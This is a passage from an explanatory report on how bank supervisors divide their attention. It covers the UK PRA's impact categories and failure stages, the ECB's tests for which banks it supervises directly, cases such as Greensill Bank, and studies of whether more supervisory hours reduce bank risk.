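A numerical score, calculated from the firm's regulatory returns, suggests a category. Supervisors then check whether the score leaves out anything important. Suppose two banks have the same assets, but one also makes payments on behalf of thirty smaller banks. Supervisors would have good reason to put that bank in a higher category. They also consider whether customers could easily get the same service elsewhere, which would reduce the damage if the firm failed.

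The PRA repeats the exercise every year. The category gives a firm a broad idea of how much contact to expect.

The PRA had five impact categories until 2023, when it moved to four. Sam Woods, its chief executive at the time, wrote in the guide's foreword that the PRA had updated its impact assessment to suit the risks it now faced, but he did not explain why it needed one category fewer. Each category now has to cover a wider range of firms, so how supervisors divide their time within a category matters more.

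### Closeness to failure

Supervisors use the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) to record how close a firm is to failure. Its stages are numbered in the opposite order from the impact categories, with the safest firms in Stage 1 and the firms that can do the most harm in Category 1.

Supervisors choose a firm's stage by looking at its business model, management, risk controls, capital and liquidity. They also consider outside conditions and whether the firm could keep operating through a disruption such as a cyberattack. They don't consider the firm's impact or how easily the authorities could wind it up, so a village credit union and a global bank can both be at Stage 3.

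| Stage | What puts a firm there | What the firm must do | What the authorities do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low risk | No particular concern | Ordinary planning for recovery and failure | Normal supervision |
| 2. Moderate risk | Weak finances, risk management or governance | Correct the weaknesses within a set period and update its recovery plan | Supervise more intensively; may demand extra reports and start contingency planning |
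| 3. Risk unless the firm acts | Significant threats to its safety and soundness | Use its recovery plan as needed and obey any restrictions | May limit dividends, bonuses, growth or activities, or require new managers |
| 4. Imminent risk | A real risk of breaching the minimum conditions for authorisation, with some chance of correction | Carry out recovery actions quickly, such as selling assets or the whole firm | Set a timetable and confirm that preparations for failure are complete |
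| 5. Failure | The firm is in resolution or winding up | Close or restructure | Manage the failure and protect insured deposits |

A recovery plan is the firm's own list of ways to repair its finances. Resolution is the Bank of England's process for managing a firm's failure. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which insures deposits, gets involved well before a firm fails. At Stage 2 it may check whether the firm's customer records are good enough for it to pay depositors quickly.

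Much of what the authorities do at each stage is optional. At Stage 3, for example, the PRA may cap a bank's growth, but the framework does not require it to. This discretion lets supervisors fit the response to the problem, but it also means that a higher stage does not guarantee firmer action.

The Prudential Regulation Authority decided before it opened not to tell firms their stage, because a firm that knew might have to disclose it publicly. The 2023 guide adds that markets should form their own view of a firm, and that disclosure could be destabilising in times of stress. If depositors learned that their bank had moved to Stage 4, they might well withdraw enough money to push it to Stage 5.

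But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether supervisors moved a firm to a higher stage soon enough. They may see some of the consequences, because the PRA has to publish information when it imposes a requirement on its own initiative, though it can withhold this information if publishing it would be unfair or would endanger the firm.

### How the judgements set the level of supervision

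The Prudential Regulation Authority describes its approach as "not formulaic", so a given category and stage do not produce a fixed number of hours.

A firm's impact category first determines how often supervisors carry out their core checks and how thorough those checks are. A worse stage in the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) then adds work in any category, while good resolvability lowers the risk that a firm poses.

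The law can require the PRA to do work even at a bank it has no concerns about. The largest UK banking groups must separate, or "ring-fence", their retail banking from riskier business, and the PRA must report every year on whether they comply. It must also meet the auditors of each systemically important bank at least once a year.

Supervisors bring all this together in a Periodic Summary Meeting, an internal review where they agree on a firm's main risks and a strategy for dealing with them. Senior staff make the major judgements. Risk specialists and advisers who do not supervise the firm from day to day challenge the supervisors' view. Depending on the firm's category, the Prudential Regulation Committee, chaired by the governor of the Bank of England, may also review the assessment.

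The PRA expects a firm to make a named senior manager responsible for dealing with each risk in the letter that follows. It may also ask how success or failure will affect that manager's pay. Firms with the lowest impact usually get a standard letter that covers issues common to their peer group.

The PRA can add to its staff's work by commissioning a "skilled person", typically a professional services firm, to investigate a bank. It now does this more often, especially at the most significant firms.

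### Two invented firms

Alder Bank has £900 billion of assets and 15 million customers. Its profits are steady and it has plenty of capital. It is in Category 1 and at PIF Stage 1.

Supervisors give Alder a lot of attention even though it is healthy. They study how it makes its money and whether its forecasts are plausible, and specialists test particular areas on site. Alder must also assess its own readiness for resolution every two years and publish a summary, and the Bank of England publishes its view of the result. According to its annual report for 2025/26, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) measures its own performance against minimum supervisory expectations for every Category 1 and Category 2 firm. Similar expectations would have helped at Northern Rock if supervisors had met them.

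Bracken Savings takes deposits from 9,000 people and lends £400 million to property developers. It is in Category 4 and also starts at Stage 1. Its supervisors compare its returns with those of similar lenders and leave most of the detail to its managers.

Then several developers fall behind on their payments. A supervisor notices that Bracken still values their half-finished buildings at last year's prices, and the PRA moves Bracken to Stage 2. The firm must correct its valuations within three months and send extra reports on its largest loans.

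The new valuations show losses. On current trends, Bracken will fall below its minimum capital within nine months, so the PRA moves it to Stage 3, stops it paying dividends and limits new lending. Bracken looks for a buyer. When the only bidder withdraws, supervisors move Bracken to Stage 4 and give it six weeks to sell its best loans or find new investors. Meanwhile, the FSCS confirms that it can identify every insured depositor. Bracken finds no new money, and at Stage 5 the FSCS pays Bracken's depositors.

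For a few months, Bracken takes up far more staff time than its category would suggest, though it stays in Category 4 throughout. The small firm in the allocation model similarly gained time when its risk rose, but the PRA describes its stages in words and doesn't attach probabilities to them. By Stage 4, much of the work is meant to reduce the harm from a failure that may happen anyway, rather than to keep Bracken open. The model leaves out this reduction in harm.

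The PRA would not necessarily regard Bracken's collapse as a supervisory mistake. Its depositors got their money and no other lender suffered. If Bracken had held large uninsured deposits from other small lenders, its failure could have spread to them, and supervisors would have had good reason to watch it more closely from the start.

### Small firms and fast-growing firms

In its business plan for 2026/27, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) counts 1,254 firms under its supervision on 1 January 2026: 568 insurers, 352 credit unions, 284 banks, 42 building societies and 8 investment firms. The plan does not break down the total by impact category or PIF stage. The closest figures are from 2013, before the change to four categories, when the PRA had about 25 firms in its highest-impact group and 1,300 in its lowest.

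Credit unions are the largest group in Category 4. As in 2013, the PRA supervises most of them through software that flags unusual returns. It also assesses them once a year in large peer groups, which can reveal shared weaknesses. It does not usually set individual capital or liquidity guidance for them, because they follow standard minimum requirements. Most need no recovery plan, but their records must allow the FSCS to pay depositors quickly.

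Supervisors treat small banks and building societies more individually, based on their category, their stage and the main risks at each firm. Since October 2025, those covered by a new policy have also had to plan how they could close while they can still pay everyone they owe. This can limit harm while taking fairly little of supervisors' time, because the firm prepares most of the plan and has it ready before supervisors need it.

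A fast-growing firm is harder to categorise because its category depends partly on returns that describe its past size, and the PRA normally reviews the category only once a year. Rapid growth can also be a warning sign, as it was at Northern Rock.

The PRA and FCA now run a joint Scale-up Unit for such firms. The unit gives each firm a dedicated contact who can help with regulatory procedures, new products and the effects of proposed rules. In February 2026, the PRA announced the unit's first members, six banks and building societies, and planned to invite interest from a second group later in the year. Eligible insurers can also use the unit.

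The unit exists mainly to help firms grow and compete, which is one of the PRA's secondary legal objectives. Supervisors may also learn about the risks of growth through regular contact with the firms. But firms put themselves forward, and a bank that is growing recklessly has little reason to volunteer. The unit therefore cannot replace a trigger for closer scrutiny whenever a firm grows unusually fast.

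### Fewer staff and longer gaps between reviews

The PRA cut its budgeted headcount by 55 full-time posts, or 4 percent, in 2025/26. Its 2026/27 budget cut the total again, from 1,527 posts to 1,385, or about 9 percent. These totals include people who write rules and process applications, so they do not show how many supervisors the PRA will lose.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) says the savings will help replace obsolete technology and pay for better use of data, which should make supervision more timely and effective. The Prudential Regulation Committee concluded that the PRA had adequate resources in 2025/26, though it acknowledged that tighter resources had made it more important to choose priorities well. The committee's conclusion is only modest reassurance, because the committee also adopts the PRA's budget and the conclusion covers the year before the larger cut.

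The allocation model suggests that a medium firm would lose a larger share of its supervisory time than a large one. In the model's first example, a 9 percent cut in total time would take about 2.8 units from each of the two firms that receive any, which is 7 percent of the large firm's time and 15 percent of the medium firm's. The business plan does not divide the PRA's actual cut among categories, but if supervisors protect their minimum work at the biggest firms, the loss would probably fall on firms in the middle of the range.

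In 2026 the PRA also began to hold Periodic Summary Meetings every two years for all firms. Some were already on that cycle, and the Bank of England (2026) announced that larger firms would start moving to it from 1 March. These larger firms would still have regular discussions with supervisors, and extra meetings when needed.

*UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (Gerken and Wallis, 2026), a letter from two senior PRA officials to bank chief executives, gave the fullest reasons for the longer review cycle. Supervisors' plans for a firm often run for more than a year, so an annual review can come before there is much to assess. Fewer meetings would also free staff to find and fix the main risks, and would reduce the burden on firms. Gerken and Wallis added that the longer cycle had "proven effective" at the firms already using it, but gave no figures on how quickly supervisors had found problems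 there.

White (2026), in the Reuters report *Britain's BoE cuts big bank oversight to every two years*, described the change as one of the authorities' responses to pressure to cut red tape and promote growth. But banks do not seem to have lobbied hard for it. White and Seers (2026), in *Banco de Inglaterra reduce a dos años la supervisión de grandes bancos*, cited two sources who said the idea came from the Bank itself. Robert Dedman, a former PRA official now at the law firm CMS, supported the change because annual meetings take up a lot of senior managers' time.

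One objection to longer gaps between formal reviews is that they delay the discovery of mistakes. If a team misjudges a bank and only the formal review would correct the mistake, moving from a review every year to one every two years raises the longest possible wait for a correction from one year to two. The average wait rises from six months to twelve if the mistake is equally likely to arise at any time.

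This overstates the effect, because supervisors still read returns, visit firms and update the PIF stage between reviews. The longer cycle matters most when the team's view of a firm is wrong, since the team will interpret new information in light of that view. People from outside the team challenge its view at the formal review, and they will now do so half as often. The two-year interval is still shorter than the three years that the FSA allowed Northern Rock, and supervisors should catch many problems sooner through continuing contact. For the largest banks, though, an annual challenge from outside the team seems worth the effort, and the PRA could keep one without holding the full meeting.

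Woods left at the end of June 2026, having noted in his plan that his successor, Katharine Braddick, might wish to change it. Norman (2026) reported in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* that her priorities were resilience, growth, innovation and transparency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026), she later said that supervisors would give materially greater weight to cyber and operational resilience. This will require more specialist time from a smaller staff.

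### London Capital and Finance

The PRA's categories measure harm to the financial system, but a firm can cause many of its customers heavy losses without disturbing that system. London Capital and Finance, for example, was a small company regulated by the FCA and outside the PRA's scheme. It sold "mini-bonds", which are loans to a company that savers cannot easily sell on. It collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people, or roughly £20,000 each.

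By the PRA's measure of systemic impact, this was a very small event, but the harm to investors was not small. Payments continued, no bank was in danger, and the government had put nearly 200 times as much money into RBS. However, many of the investors had little experience and stood to lose much of their savings, and ordinary deposit insurance did not cover them. The government later set up a special scheme to compensate many of them in part.

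One reply is that different authorities consider different harms. The PRA's main concern with banks is the stability of the system, and the FSCS protects most of their small depositors. The PRA has a separate legal duty to protect insurance policyholders, while the FCA is responsible for protecting consumers more generally. Under an agreement between the PRA and the FCA, each concentrates on the risks to its own objectives, stays alert to the other's concerns and passes on relevant information.

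This is a good defence of the PRA's categories, because a bank supervisor that tried to prevent every serious loss to consumers would have less time for the banks that could cause a crisis. But it does little to defend the whole system, because the FCA was responsible for consumers and still missed the danger.

The FCA also had to divide its attention among more than 50,000 firms, and London Capital and Finance was one of the many without a dedicated supervisor. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge who investigated the case, concluded in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. A financial adviser had warned the FCA about the company as early as 2015. Members of the public also raised concerns, but contact-centre staff often failed to pass them on. Some staff even reassured callers that the company was authorised, although the FCA did not regulate the bond sales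 in the way callers might have assumed.

The FCA could not have given every small firm its own supervisor, but it had already received the warnings. A regulator that relies on triggers to supervise its lowest tier of firms needs enough trained staff to recognise a serious warning and the power to act on it, even when the product is at the edge of its remit.

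## The euro area's division of banks between the ECB and national supervisors, from 2014

The Federal Reserve and the PRA sort firms into tiers within a single supervisory system. In the euro area, officials first decide which authority supervises a bank. Under the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which began work in November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises "significant institutions", while national authorities supervise "less significant institutions" under ECB oversight.

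### Why the euro crisis moved supervision to the ECB

Until 2014 each country supervised its own banks, even those with large businesses elsewhere in the euro area. The debt crisis that began in 2010 showed how closely banks and governments depended on each other. A government that rescued its banks had to borrow more, which made investors doubt that it could repay. The banks held much of that government's debt, so they looked weaker too. EU governments concluded that coordination between national supervisors was not enough, as they wrote in the preamble to the 2013 regulation that created the new system, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026).

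A more immediate reason for creating a single supervisor was the euro area's shared rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). At a summit in June 2012, leaders agreed that the ESM could put capital directly into banks once an effective single supervisor existed. Countries that might have to pay to rescue another country's bank had good reason to want a supervisor that did not answer to that country's government.

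The preamble also warns that smaller banks can threaten financial stability. Governments therefore made the ECB responsible for the whole system and gave it the power to license every bank. But national authorities knew their local banks well, so they kept daily supervision of the small ones.

### The five tests

A bank can become significant under any of five tests:

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
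| Size | Total assets above €30 billion |
| National economy | Assets of at least €5 billion and at least 20 percent of the country's GDP |
| Cross-border activity | Assets above €5 billion, bank subsidiaries in at least two other participating countries, and more than 20 percent of assets or liabilities in such countries |
| Public assistance | A request for direct help from the ESM, or receipt of it |
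| Three largest | One of the three largest banks in its country |

The ECB can choose whether to directly supervise a bank that meets only the cross-border test, whereas a bank that meets any of the other tests normally comes under its direct supervision. A national authority can also tell the ECB that a bank below these thresholds is important to the domestic economy. The ECB then considers how complex and interconnected the bank is, and whether other firms could replace its services.

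The 20 percent test matters only in countries with a GDP below €150 billion, because in a larger economy any bank that passes it already has more than €30 billion in assets. In a country with a GDP of €60 billion, the threshold is €12 billion. The three-largest test can cover much smaller banks, since it has no minimum size.

The ECB applies the tests to whole groups, including their subsidiaries and branches outside the EU. If a group is significant, so is every bank in it. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) counts 2,139 less significant institutions and 112 significant groups, which contain 820 institutions. By July 2026, the ECB's *List of supervised banks* included 110 directly supervised groups.

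These tests measure the impact of a bank's failure much more than its probability. Only the public assistance test reflects a bank's distress, and it brings closer supervision very late, once the bank needs a rescue.

### L-Bank and the exception for "particular circumstances"

The ECB can leave a bank with its national supervisor, even if the bank meets a test for significance, when "particular circumstances" make it inappropriate to classify the bank as significant. Under the regulations, the ECB must interpret this phrase strictly, judge each bank separately and review any exception at least once a year. It cannot make an exception for a bank that is significant because of public assistance.

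L-Bank, the development bank of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, sought an exemption from direct ECB supervision. It had about €70 billion in assets, more than twice the size threshold, but the state owned and guaranteed it. L-Bank argued that its business was so safe that German supervision would be enough.

L-Bank argued only that national supervision would serve the regulation's aims adequately. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2017 because, to qualify for an exception, a bank had to show that national supervision would serve those aims better than ECB supervision. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in May 2019.

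L-Bank was very unlikely to fail, so an hour spent supervising it probably prevented less harm than an hour at a weaker bank half its size. The ruling did not commit the ECB to many hours there, however, because the tests decide only who supervises a bank, and the ECB can supervise a safe bank lightly. The ruling also avoided a more generous exception, which would have relied on judgements like the low probability score that the FSA gave Northern Rock.

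L-Bank left ECB supervision a few weeks later anyway, because EU legislators had amended the main banking directive to exclude it and other German development banks.

### Reviews and the three-year rule

Each year the ECB checks whether significant banks still meet a test for significance, and national authorities check whether any of the other banks they supervise now do. Both must also repeat the check after a major change, such as a merger or the sale of a large business.

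A bank can be classified as significant based on its figures for a single year-end. To return to national supervision, it must normally fall short of the size, national economy and cross-border criteria for three calendar years in a row. The same three-year rule applies to a bank that drops out of its country's top three. A bank that received money from the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) must wait three years after repaying it.

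Suppose Cedar Bank, an invented lender in a large euro area country, has no foreign subsidiaries and is only the sixth-largest bank there, so only the size test matters. Its assets grow as follows:

- **December 2027:** Cedar has €28 billion in assets and remains less significant.
- **December 2028:** It has €33 billion.
- **2029:** The national authority reports the change. The ECB lets Cedar comment in writing, and in November it notifies the bank that it is now significant.
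- **January 2030:** The ECB takes over. It had to give at least a month's notice and start within 12 months of its decision.
- **December 2031 to December 2033:** Cedar sells some of its loans and ends the three years with €29 billion, €28 billion and €27 billion.
- **2034:** The ECB decides to end direct supervision, again with at least a month's notice.

At the handover in 2030, the national authority gives the ECB a report on Cedar's risks and supervisory history. The authority normally finishes any formal decisions already under way, though the ECB can take them over.

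If Cedar passed €30 billion in January 2028, almost two years would go by before the ECB took charge. That delay could matter a great deal if the bank were growing recklessly. The slow return to national supervision does less harm, because it mainly means some extra attention for a bank that has become less important. It also stops a bank near the threshold from changing supervisors every year or two, or from leaving ECB supervision by shrinking its balance sheet for one December.

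If Cedar had ended 2032 with €31 billion, it would have had to start the three years again. Similarly, the Estonian group LHV interrupted its three-year period by meeting the national economy test again at the end of 2024 (ECB, 2025).

A change of ownership can move a bank between supervisors much faster. Unicaja, a significant Spanish group, sold Banco Europeo de Finanzas on 28 July 2025, and the Spanish authorities took over the bank's supervision on 23 November. In the other direction, a subsidiary of Crédit Agricole bought the French group Milleis on 30 April 2026, and the ECB became Milleis's direct supervisor 30 days later.

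The annual assessment for 2025 moved no bank between ECB and national supervision. Five banks remained significant, but for a different legal reason than before. The assessment and the reviews prompted by changes in banking groups led to 51 formal decisions, according to the ECB's annual report (2026).

### Joint supervisory teams

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff. An ECB official coordinates the team, with help from sub-coordinators from the national authorities. The coordinator is generally not from the bank's home country, which should make it harder for a government to protect a favoured bank.

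National staff know local law, languages and markets. They help with daily assessments and inspections and may draft decisions, but must follow the ECB's instructions in this work. Because national authorities employ many team members, the ECB has only partial control over how many people work on each bank.

The coordinators and their ECB colleagues each work in one of three departments, according to The Brussels Times' *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks* (2026). One covers systemic and international banks, and another covers universal and diversified banks. The third supervises significant banks with specialised businesses and oversees less significant banks.

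### How the ECB varies its effort among significant banks

The ECB gives more attention to banks that are larger, riskier, more complex or more important to the financial system. Each bank's supervisory team draws up a yearly programme of risk assessments, work required by law and extra reviews suited to that bank.

The core of this programme is the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), in which the team scores the bank's business model, governance, capital risks and liquidity risks. The results help determine how much extra capital the bank must hold and what it must fix. Since 2023 teams have been able to spread parts of this assessment over several years, and in 2025 the ECB did so for 75 percent of its elements. A "risk tolerance framework" also lets teams spend less time on minor risks and more on serious ones.

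In 2025 supervisors also launched 163 on-site inspections at significant banks, or about 1.5 per bank. The total was almost the same as in 2024, but the subjects changed:

| Subject | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 44 | 40 |
| Internal governance | 24 | 31 |
| IT risk | 19 | 22 |
| Business model and profitability | 22 | 15 |
| Interest rate and credit spread risk outside trading | 18 | 9 |
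| Operational resilience | 2 | 8 |
| All other subjects | 36 | 38 |

The number of inspections was nearly fixed, so more work on governance and operations meant less on interest rates and business models. One year's figures can't show whether this was the right choice, partly because supervisors also study these risks off-site.

Banks' requests create some of the workload. Supervisors launched another 77 investigations of internal models, the formulas that large banks use to calculate their capital requirements. More than 90 percent of these followed a bank's request, usually for approval of a new or changed model, so requests accounted for more than a quarter of the 240 inspections and model investigations combined. A bank with complicated models can therefore take up a lot of specialist time without being especially dangerous.

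### Oversight of less significant banks

Less significant banks hold about 15 percent of the system's banking assets. There were 1,828 of them in the third quarter of 2025, counting each group once, and 77 percent were in Germany and Austria. Most are retail or consumer lenders, often regional savings banks or cooperatives. On these figures, the average significant bank is roughly 90 times as large as the average less significant one.

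National authorities decide how to supervise each small bank, within common standards. The ECB can issue guidelines and general instructions to these authorities, request information and carry out its own inspections, but it cannot normally tell an authority what to do about a particular bank.

The ECB uses two separate labels to direct its oversight. A "high-impact" bank is one that would do the most damage if it failed, because of its size, economic importance, cross-border activity or business model. A "high-risk" bank is one in the worst condition. A bank can have either label, both or neither. The ECB generally classes at least three less significant banks per country as high-impact. This ensures some coverage in every country, but a bank can be high-impact in a small country when a bank of the same size in Germany would not be.

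Minimum engagement comes mainly from the SREP, which national authorities carry out for these banks too. Under European Banking Authority guidelines revised in 2022, supervisors should fully assess the most important banks every year and the smallest at least every three years. They can do more whenever a bank's condition worsens.

National authorities must tell the ECB if any less significant bank deteriorates rapidly and significantly. For banks that the ECB selects by risk and impact, they must also notify it of major steps, such as removing directors or appointing a special manager. They normally send the draft decision at least ten days before they plan to adopt it, so that the ECB can comment. Each year they report on their supervision of these banks.

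The ECB can take over direct supervision of a less significant bank when necessary to ensure "consistent application of high supervisory standards". It can do so on its own initiative, after consulting the national authority, or at that authority's request. Possible reasons include the bank being close to meeting one of the five tests for significance, its links to other banks, or the national authority's failure to follow ECB instructions.

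The ECB used this power to take over supervision of two growing banks, RBS Holdings in the Netherlands and Revolut's European group in Lithuania, before they met any of the five tests. By the end of 2024, RBS Holdings had passed €30 billion and Revolut had passed the national economy test. Using the power early avoids a delay like Cedar Bank's, provided that officials notice the growth and choose to act.

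### PNB Banka

PNB Banka was a small Latvian lender, with well under €1 billion in assets, that had struggled for some time to meet its capital requirements. Latvia's supervisor asked the ECB to take over the bank's supervision, and the ECB did so in April 2019. An inspection then found that the bank's assets were worth much less than its accounts showed. In August, the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, decided the case did not justify using its special powers, and the bank went into insolvency under Latvian law.

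The ECB took over supervision too late to save the bank, but a new supervisor can still determine a bank's losses and stop its managers from delaying its failure. Four months was quick compared with how long the bank had been in difficulty.

The case gives less support to the idea that the takeover power makes up for weak national supervision in general, because the Latvian authority recognised the problem and asked for help. If a national authority wrongly believed that a bank was sound, the ECB would find it harder to know when to step in.

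### Greensill Bank

Greensill Bank, in Bremen, Germany, belonged to the finance company Greensill Capital. It attracted savers with relatively high interest rates and used much of their money to finance companies linked to the steel businessman Sanjeev Gupta. Its assets grew from well under €1 billion at the end of 2018 to nearly €4 billion a year later and about €4.5 billion by the end of 2020.

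Germany's supervisor, BaFin, ordered a special audit. The bank could not prove the existence of some payments that it said Gupta's companies owed it. BaFin froze the bank in March 2021, and it entered insolvency that month. Deposit insurance schemes covered most private savers but not the dozens of German towns that had placed money there.

The bank never came near the size threshold. Its assets of €4.5 billion were 15 percent of the amount required and tiny compared with the German economy. In one of the smallest euro area countries, a bank of that size might well have been among the three largest and so supervised by the ECB from the start.

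Greensill also shows a gap in the notification rules. National authorities must report a rapid deterioration, but a fast-growing bank can look healthy while its profits and assets rise on paper. The main warning sign was growth combined with heavy lending to one group of companies. This pattern is visible in ordinary returns, but someone or some software has to look for it, and staff then have to check whether the loans are real.

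It is hard to say whether direct ECB supervision would have prevented the losses. An ECB team would probably have asked about the Gupta loans, but BaFin also had the legal power to ask. The case is stronger evidence for a growth trigger than for a lower size threshold, because a threshold low enough to include Greensill would also have covered many slow-growing local banks and taken staff away from larger ones.

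Supervisors have since paid more attention to growth. According to the ECB, they systematically analysed rapid growth at individual less significant banks in 2021. Their work in 2025 included identifying less significant banks that were growing materially in their key businesses.

### The efficiency reforms of 2025 and 2026

The ECB has been trying to free supervisors from routine work. In 2024 it began reforming its annual review of banks, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), and expected to finish in 2026. In 2025 it adopted its SREP decisions six weeks earlier than in previous years and focused them more on severe or structural problems. Teams now raise lesser findings during the year and follow them up according to their seriousness.

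A second package, called "next-level supervision", covers most of the other work. Since January 2026, standard securitisations that transfer risk to investors have gone through a faster approval process, with checks on a sample afterwards. The ECB also plans shorter, more focused inspections and simpler stress tests. It is relaxing its approval of some model changes, depending on their risk, which should reduce the work that banks' requests create.

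In June 2026 the ECB reported on a review of about 130 of its publications. *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026), a briefing by lawyers at PwC, reports that the ECB chose 39 of them to withdraw or replace. The ECB also confirmed that a bank's departure from its guidance should not be enough on its own to prompt action against the bank. Supervisors must connect their concern to the law and to a risk at that bank. This should discourage them from spending time on harmless departures, though it may take them longer to justify action on a real problem.

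The results published so far mostly concern speed and workload. The number of new supervisory measures fell in 2025, which could mean either that banks had fewer weaknesses or that supervisors were more willing to let minor ones pass. The ECB is developing a way to evaluate its effectiveness, but admits that the effects of supervision may appear late, may not show up in financial data and may depend on outside events.

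The ECB planned a 2026 review of how often and how deeply supervisors assess less significant banks, focusing on small and simple ones. Longer intervals between assessments would be risky for a bank like Greensill, whose assets multiplied within a year, unless rapid growth automatically triggered more frequent assessments.

These reforms work within existing law, so they do not change the €30 billion threshold. Changing it would require EU governments to amend the 2013 regulation unanimously. The European Commission must review the regulation every three years, but it postponed the review due in 2020 until 2022 because of the pandemic and other banking legislation.

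Inflation has lowered the €30 billion threshold in real terms. Euro area consumer prices rose by roughly 30 percent between 2013 and 2025, so €30 billion is now worth about €23 billion in 2013 prices. A bank can therefore become significant without growing in real terms. The 20 percent test does not have this problem, because GDP rises with prices too. Linking the size threshold to prices would leave some medium-sized banks with national supervisors, but it would not help catch a small bank that is growing too fast.

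## What studies found about closer supervision and size thresholds

Every scheme for dividing supervisors' time assumes that spending more time on a bank makes it safer. Economists find this hard to test because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that already worry them.

Suppose supervisors spend 100 hours a year on each of 100 sound banks and 400 hours on each of 100 troubled ones. Two sound banks and ten troubled ones fail. If 20 of the troubled banks would have failed with only 100 hours each, the extra supervision halved the number of failures among them, even though a simple comparison would show closely watched banks failing five times as often as the others.

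*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found in a simple comparison that banks that received more hours of Federal Reserve supervision had more bad loans, more volatile profits and lower returns. Because supervisors spend more time on weak banks, a convincing study needs banks that got extra attention for reasons unrelated to their condition. Researchers have used old district boundaries, an office relocation and near-random inspections to find such banks.

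### Large banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve's twelve districts still follow boundaries from 1913, so a bank's size rank within its district depends partly on where it is. At the end of 2014, a bank with $20 billion in assets would have been the third largest in the St Louis district but far below the top five in New York's.

Hirtle and colleagues suspected that each district's managers concentrate on their own biggest banks. They defined "top" banks as the five largest in each district, plus any others close in size to the fifth. Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 showed that these banks received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity, condition and confidential rating would predict.

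The economists then matched each top bank with two similar banks in other districts, neither of which ranked near the top. Their sample contained 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks from 1991 to 2014. Bad loans as a share of lending were about a quarter lower at the top banks, though this difference only just passed a fairly loose statistical test. The top banks' return on assets was about 40 percent less volatile. The gap in bad loans widened during industry downturns, when a failure is most likely to hurt other banks.

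For the years with time records, Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20 percent more supervisory hours reduced earnings volatility by about 9 percent. A bank without the added hours would need extra capital worth roughly 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets to be equally safe. They do not claim that supervisors could therefore let banks hold less capital.

The main weakness is that a region's leading bank may differ from its matches in ways the data miss. It might have more loyal customers, for example, or find it easier to hire good managers. The results held when the economists also matched banks on recent profits, growth and stock market value, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The study also provides little evidence about the very largest banks, because they had no suitable matches. The biggest top bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets.

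The top banks did not receive significantly more supervisory findings, even though supervisors spent more hours on them. Supervisors may have persuaded these banks to fix problems before a formal finding was written, or the banks may have been safer and had fewer problems to find. Either way, the number of findings is a poor measure of what supervision achieves.

### Moving hours in a crisis

Eisenbach and colleagues used the same district rankings and added two other sources of variation. A bank tends to get fewer hours from supervisors when other banks in its district are large or troubled, because the banks share the same supervisors. Small, simple banks with good ratings need an examination only every two years, so supervisors spend much less time on them in the year after an examination.

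The sample covers about 770 bank holding companies from 1998 to 2014. "Severe stress" means a bank failed or received one of the two worst ratings.

| Outcome in the following year | Average probability | Estimated reduction if hours double |
|---|---|---|
| Severe stress | 5.3% | 2.3 percentage points |
| Very low return on assets | about 10% | 2 percentage points |
| Failure | 0.5% | about 1 percentage point |

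Without the correction for supervisors' choices, the estimated effect on severe stress was close to zero.

The last row cannot be literally true for an average bank, because a probability of 0.5 percent cannot fall by a full point. The estimate extrapolates from a small change in hours to a very large one. It also depends heavily on examination schedules at small banks, because only one top-ranked bank in the sample failed. The estimate for severe stress is more believable, and the different sources of variation gave broadly similar results.

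The findings could still reflect regional recessions, which can overload supervisors and weaken banks at the same time. The economists controlled for each bank's current rating, and further checks gave similar results, but a rating may not yet reflect the latest bad news.

The study also estimates what the Federal Reserve gave up when it changed its priorities after the 2007–09 crisis. The Fed's supervisory staff grew by about half, but its workload grew faster at first because existing banks deteriorated and firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under its supervision. The estimated shadow cost of supervisors' time rose by more than 50 percent between 2006 and 2009 and did not return to roughly its old level until 2014.

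Meanwhile, supervisors shifted attention to large banks. After allowing for size and ratings, supervisory hours fell by about 20 percent at banks with less than $10 billion in assets and rose by about 90 percent at larger ones. In the model, this shift reduced risk at large banks but increased it by more at small ones. Average distress rose whether the economists counted all banks equally or weighted them by assets, though the weighted increase was much smaller.

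The shift may still have been right, because one giant bank's failure can do far more damage than several small failures with the same total assets, though the model does not measure how much more. The model suggests that hiring earlier would have made the choice easier. If the Federal Reserve had already had its 2014 resources in 2007, average distress from 2007 to 2013 would have been about 10 percent lower. These figures come from simulations, which assume that the estimated effect of an hour of supervision would stay the same after a major change in staffing.

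### The loss of the thrift examiners

A more dramatic case comes from American savings and loans, also called thrifts, which took savings deposits and traditionally made home loans. In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank for the ninth district was based in Little Rock, Arkansas, until officials in Washington ordered it to move to Dallas.

Most of its supervisors refused to go. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the supervision department's 48 employees left the department, and most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts. Recruitment was slow, and in 1986 the national authority sent 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations.

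*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared the affected thrifts with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules. The thrifts that lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived.

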